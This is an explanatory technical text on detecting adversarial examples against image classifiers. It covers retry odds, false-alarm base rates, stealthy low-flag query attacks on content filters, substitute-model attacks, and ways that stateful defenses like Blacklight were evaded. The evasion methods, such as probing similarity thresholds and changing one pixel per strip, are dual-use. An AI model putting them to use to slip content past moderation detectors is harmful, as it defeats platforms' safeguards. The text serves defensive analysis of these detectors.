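A detector without randomness always gives the same answer for the same image, so repeating a failed attempt achieves nothing. A value of p = 0.01 might also mean that the attack always works on 1% of images and never on the rest. In that case, an attacker who needs one particular image accepted would have a 1% chance, even after 300 runs of the same attack. If any image will do, the attacker only has to find one of the vulnerable ones.

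Dependence between tries can also favour the attacker. Each answer reveals something about the system's decision boundaries, so later tries can have a higher p than earlier ones. An image that has worked once against a fixed detector will keep working until the defender changes something.

An attacker with a similar model can do most of this learning unseen. Adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained copies of a detector, so the attacker can make hundreds of failed attempts on a private copy and submit only the best result. If practice raises p to 0.8 and lowers d to 0.1, the chance of success before the first alarm rises from 1.1% to 89%. Values of p and d measured against an attacker without such a model are a poor guide to how this attacker will perform.

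### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 inputs, it will raise an average of 0.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0009%, or nine in a million. The usual test sets are too small to measure a rate this low. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate was below about 0.03%.

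False alarms also limit the penalties a defender can impose. At a 1% false positive rate, an honest user who uploads 100 images has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm, so a service that banned people after one alarm would ban most honest users who upload that many.

Counting alarms per user works much better. Suppose the service bans anyone who sets off five alarms in 20 uploads. If false alarms are independent, an honest user has about a one in 730,000 chance of being banned over a given set of 20. An attacker with p = 0.01 and d = 0.9 who keeps trying has a 5.4% chance of succeeding before the fifth alarm. But honest users' false alarms may not be independent, because someone with a noisy camera could set off the detector with every photograph. The attacker can also stay below the limit by mixing in ordinary images. At three tries per 20 uploads, 300 tries take 2,000 uploads.

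### The price of a flagged query

Most research on attacks that can only submit inputs and see the resulting labels counts the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong cost when a query can get an account suspended. They propose

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. In their experiments, "flagged" means that the classifier itself puts the image in the class the attacker wants to escape, such as nudity. No adversarial example detector is involved, but the same formula applies to a detector's alarms.

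Existing attacks were conspicuous. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median L₂ distance of 10 or L∞ distance of 8/255 on ImageNet.

| Attack | Distance | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L₂ | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary | L₂ | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | L₂ | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

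The attacks use many of these queries to measure how far the original image is from the classifier's decision boundary in some direction. They do this by binary search, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval, so about half of the search's queries land on the flagged side.

Debenedetti and colleagues replace the binary search with the solution to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, you start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. The attacker similarly starts from an image that the filter accepts and moves towards the forbidden image in small steps until the filter flags a query. With two eggs, you can search faster by taking large steps until the first egg breaks, then small steps up from the last safe floor. For an interval divided into 10,000 steps, the query counts are roughly as follows.

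| Search | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 14 | 7 |
| One line search | Up to 10,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage line search | Up to 200 | 2 |

The method worked well for RayS. On three image classification tasks, the stealthy version needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach an L∞ distance of 8/255, less than half as many as the original, but two to three times as many unflagged ones. One variant used a two-stage search and stopped measuring a distance once it was clearly an improvement. On ImageNet, this variant needed fewer queries of both kinds than the original.

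Stealth required many more extra queries for L₂ attacks. On ImageNet, the stealthiest version of HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.56, from 953 to about 611, but raised unflagged ones from about 800 to 1.1 million. Under the cost formula, it saves money only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate the ratio at 1,000 to 10,000 from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules, so the stealthy attack could cost more or less than the standard one.

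They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. To reach a median L∞ distance of 32/255, which is noticeable, ordinary RayS needed 172 flagged queries and the stealthy version needed 79. Facebook restricts an account for a day after seven violations. If a platform with that rule used this detector, an attacker would need about 25 accounts for the ordinary attack and 12 for the stealthy one. A patient attacker might need fewer, since the first restriction lasts only a day.

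Debenedetti and colleagues suggest judging defenses by how many flagged queries an attack needs before it works, which a success rate alone doesn't show. An adversarial example detector could raise that number by also flagging some of the altered images that the classifier lets through, which would make the slow line search risky, but they did not test this. Attacks that rely entirely on transfer need no flagged queries, although they succeed less often.

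### Rejections and substitute models

To improve transfer, an attacker can train a substitute model on the target's outputs. *Beware the Black-Box* tested nine defenses against this kind of attack, including two that can reject inputs. The attacker had between 1% and 100% of the original training images, labelled them by querying the defended system, trained a substitute on them, and attacked the substitute.

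One of the two was the noise-based detector by Roth and colleagues, which white-box attacks had already defeated. The table shows the share of untargeted MIM attacks that caused an undetected error on CIFAR-10. MIM is a version of BIM that carries over part of each step's direction to the next.

| Training images available to the attacker | No defense | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.7% | 10.3% |
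| 25% | 40.3% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 57.4% | 38.9% |
| 75% | 60.8% | 41.2% |
| 100% | 74.1% | 42.2% |

On average, the detector improved robustness by 19.3 percentage points, but by only 2.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

The detector also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on Fashion-MNIST. If that loss came entirely from false alarms, rejecting the same share of images at random would have improved robustness by about 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on Fashion-MNIST. On that assumption, the detector did somewhat better than random rejection on one dataset and much worse on the other.

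The second system, BUZz, did far better. It runs several classifiers, each of which first applies its own secret transformation to the image, and rejects the image unless they all agree. Against the attacker with all the training images, its larger version improved robustness by 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 80.9 on Fashion-MNIST, while lowering ordinary accuracy by 17 and 16 points. A smaller version improved robustness on CIFAR-10 by 49.3 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 8.

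The paper suggests that rejections helped both systems by depriving the attacker of training data. The attacker discarded rejected images because the substitute had no class for rejection. This was the attacker's choice, and the paper leaves open whether using those images would help. The attacker also trained a single ordinary network as the substitute. Carlini and Wagner got past MagNet's secret autoencoders by training many of their own, and a similar attack on BUZz, using many guessed transformations, would be a harder test.

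### Detecting a series of similar queries

Query-based attacks submit thousands of nearly identical images, especially during a line search. A stateful defense looks for this pattern instead of judging each image separately. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes how such a defense stores features of past queries, compares each new query with them, and rejects the query or bans the account if the similarity passes a threshold. One stateful defense, Blacklight, reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to 0%.

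Those attacks were not designed to vary their queries. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, 2023) first probed a defense to learn how different two queries had to be to avoid detection, then made the attack's queries at least that different. On several datasets, this raised attack success rates from almost 0% to almost 100%.

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) found an even simpler way past Blacklight, which compares small strips of pixels. Changing one pixel in each strip was enough to make Blacklight treat two similar images as unrelated. Their own detector adds randomness to the comparison. It also checks whether the classifier's confidence follows a pattern over time, as it does when each query builds on the last. This second check is meant to avoid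 flagging harmless sequences, such as stills from a security camera.

On ImageNet, the new detector caught essentially all attack queries, and 6% of the queries it flagged were harmless. Blacklight caught 91% of attack queries, and 42% of the queries it flagged were harmless. (The paper calls the 6% a false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of harmless queries that are flagged.) Attacks would be much rarer in most real traffic than in this test, so a larger share of the flagged queries would be harmless.

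There is less evidence that the defense works against adaptive attackers. Lee and colleagues tried Feng and colleagues' attack on only 20 images per dataset, and only against the similarity check. It never succeeded within 50,000 queries, though they acknowledge that other attacks might. The same attack also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and succeeded on only 35% to 55% of ImageNet images. Feng and colleagues reported much higher success rates against stateful defenses, so this version of the attack may have been weaker than the original. The tests also didn't include any attempt to disguise the pattern over time, for example by sending queries in a different order.

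Stateful detection also has no effect on an attacker who practises on a substitute model and sends the target a single image. Defenses that track each account separately fail if the attacker spreads the queries over several accounts.

### Where detection pays

A detector is most useful when attackers have a lot to lose with each attempt. Someone who submits an altered identity document to a bank may get only one try, under a name that the bank can trace, and an alarm can prompt a member of staff to review the document. The reviewer only has to notice that the classifier's label is wrong for the picture, which doesn't require seeing the perturbation. Even a detector that misses half of such attacks could deter many people, provided false alarms are rare enough for staff to check every alarm.

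In the opposite case, the attacker can own a copy of the classifier. Someone who buys a malware scanner can test files on a disconnected computer until one passes, and the defender has no account to ban. Retries take only computing time, and the defender sees only the attempt that works. A detector then helps only if almost no attacks can get past it, which is the same problem as making the classifier robust.

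False alarms can also do more harm than the attacks the detector prevents. A photo service can hold an upload for an hour with little harm, but a self-driving car has to act immediately. If the attacker wants the input to be rejected, setting off an alarm is a success, and a more sensitive detector makes the attack easier.

### Detection as one layer

Security engineers rarely expect a single measure to stop every attack, and an imperfect detector could be one layer among several. The chance that an attack passes two detectors is

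P(passes A) × P(passes B, given that it passed A)

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs, a system that rejects any input flagged by either can wrongly reject up to 2% of them.

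Detectors that judge the same image tend to fail together, as the weak detectors that He et al. combined did. Multiplying their separately measured miss rates would therefore greatly overstate the protection they provide together.

Defensive layers that rely on different information are harder to defeat together. Gradient descent on the pixels can't make an account older, supply a verified phone number or erase a record of earlier alarms, so the attacker has to get around those checks separately. But the checks help only against someone who needs an account and many tries that the defender can see. An attacker with a good substitute model can do the trial and error offline, and so can still defeat both a pixel-based detector and a limit on alarms.
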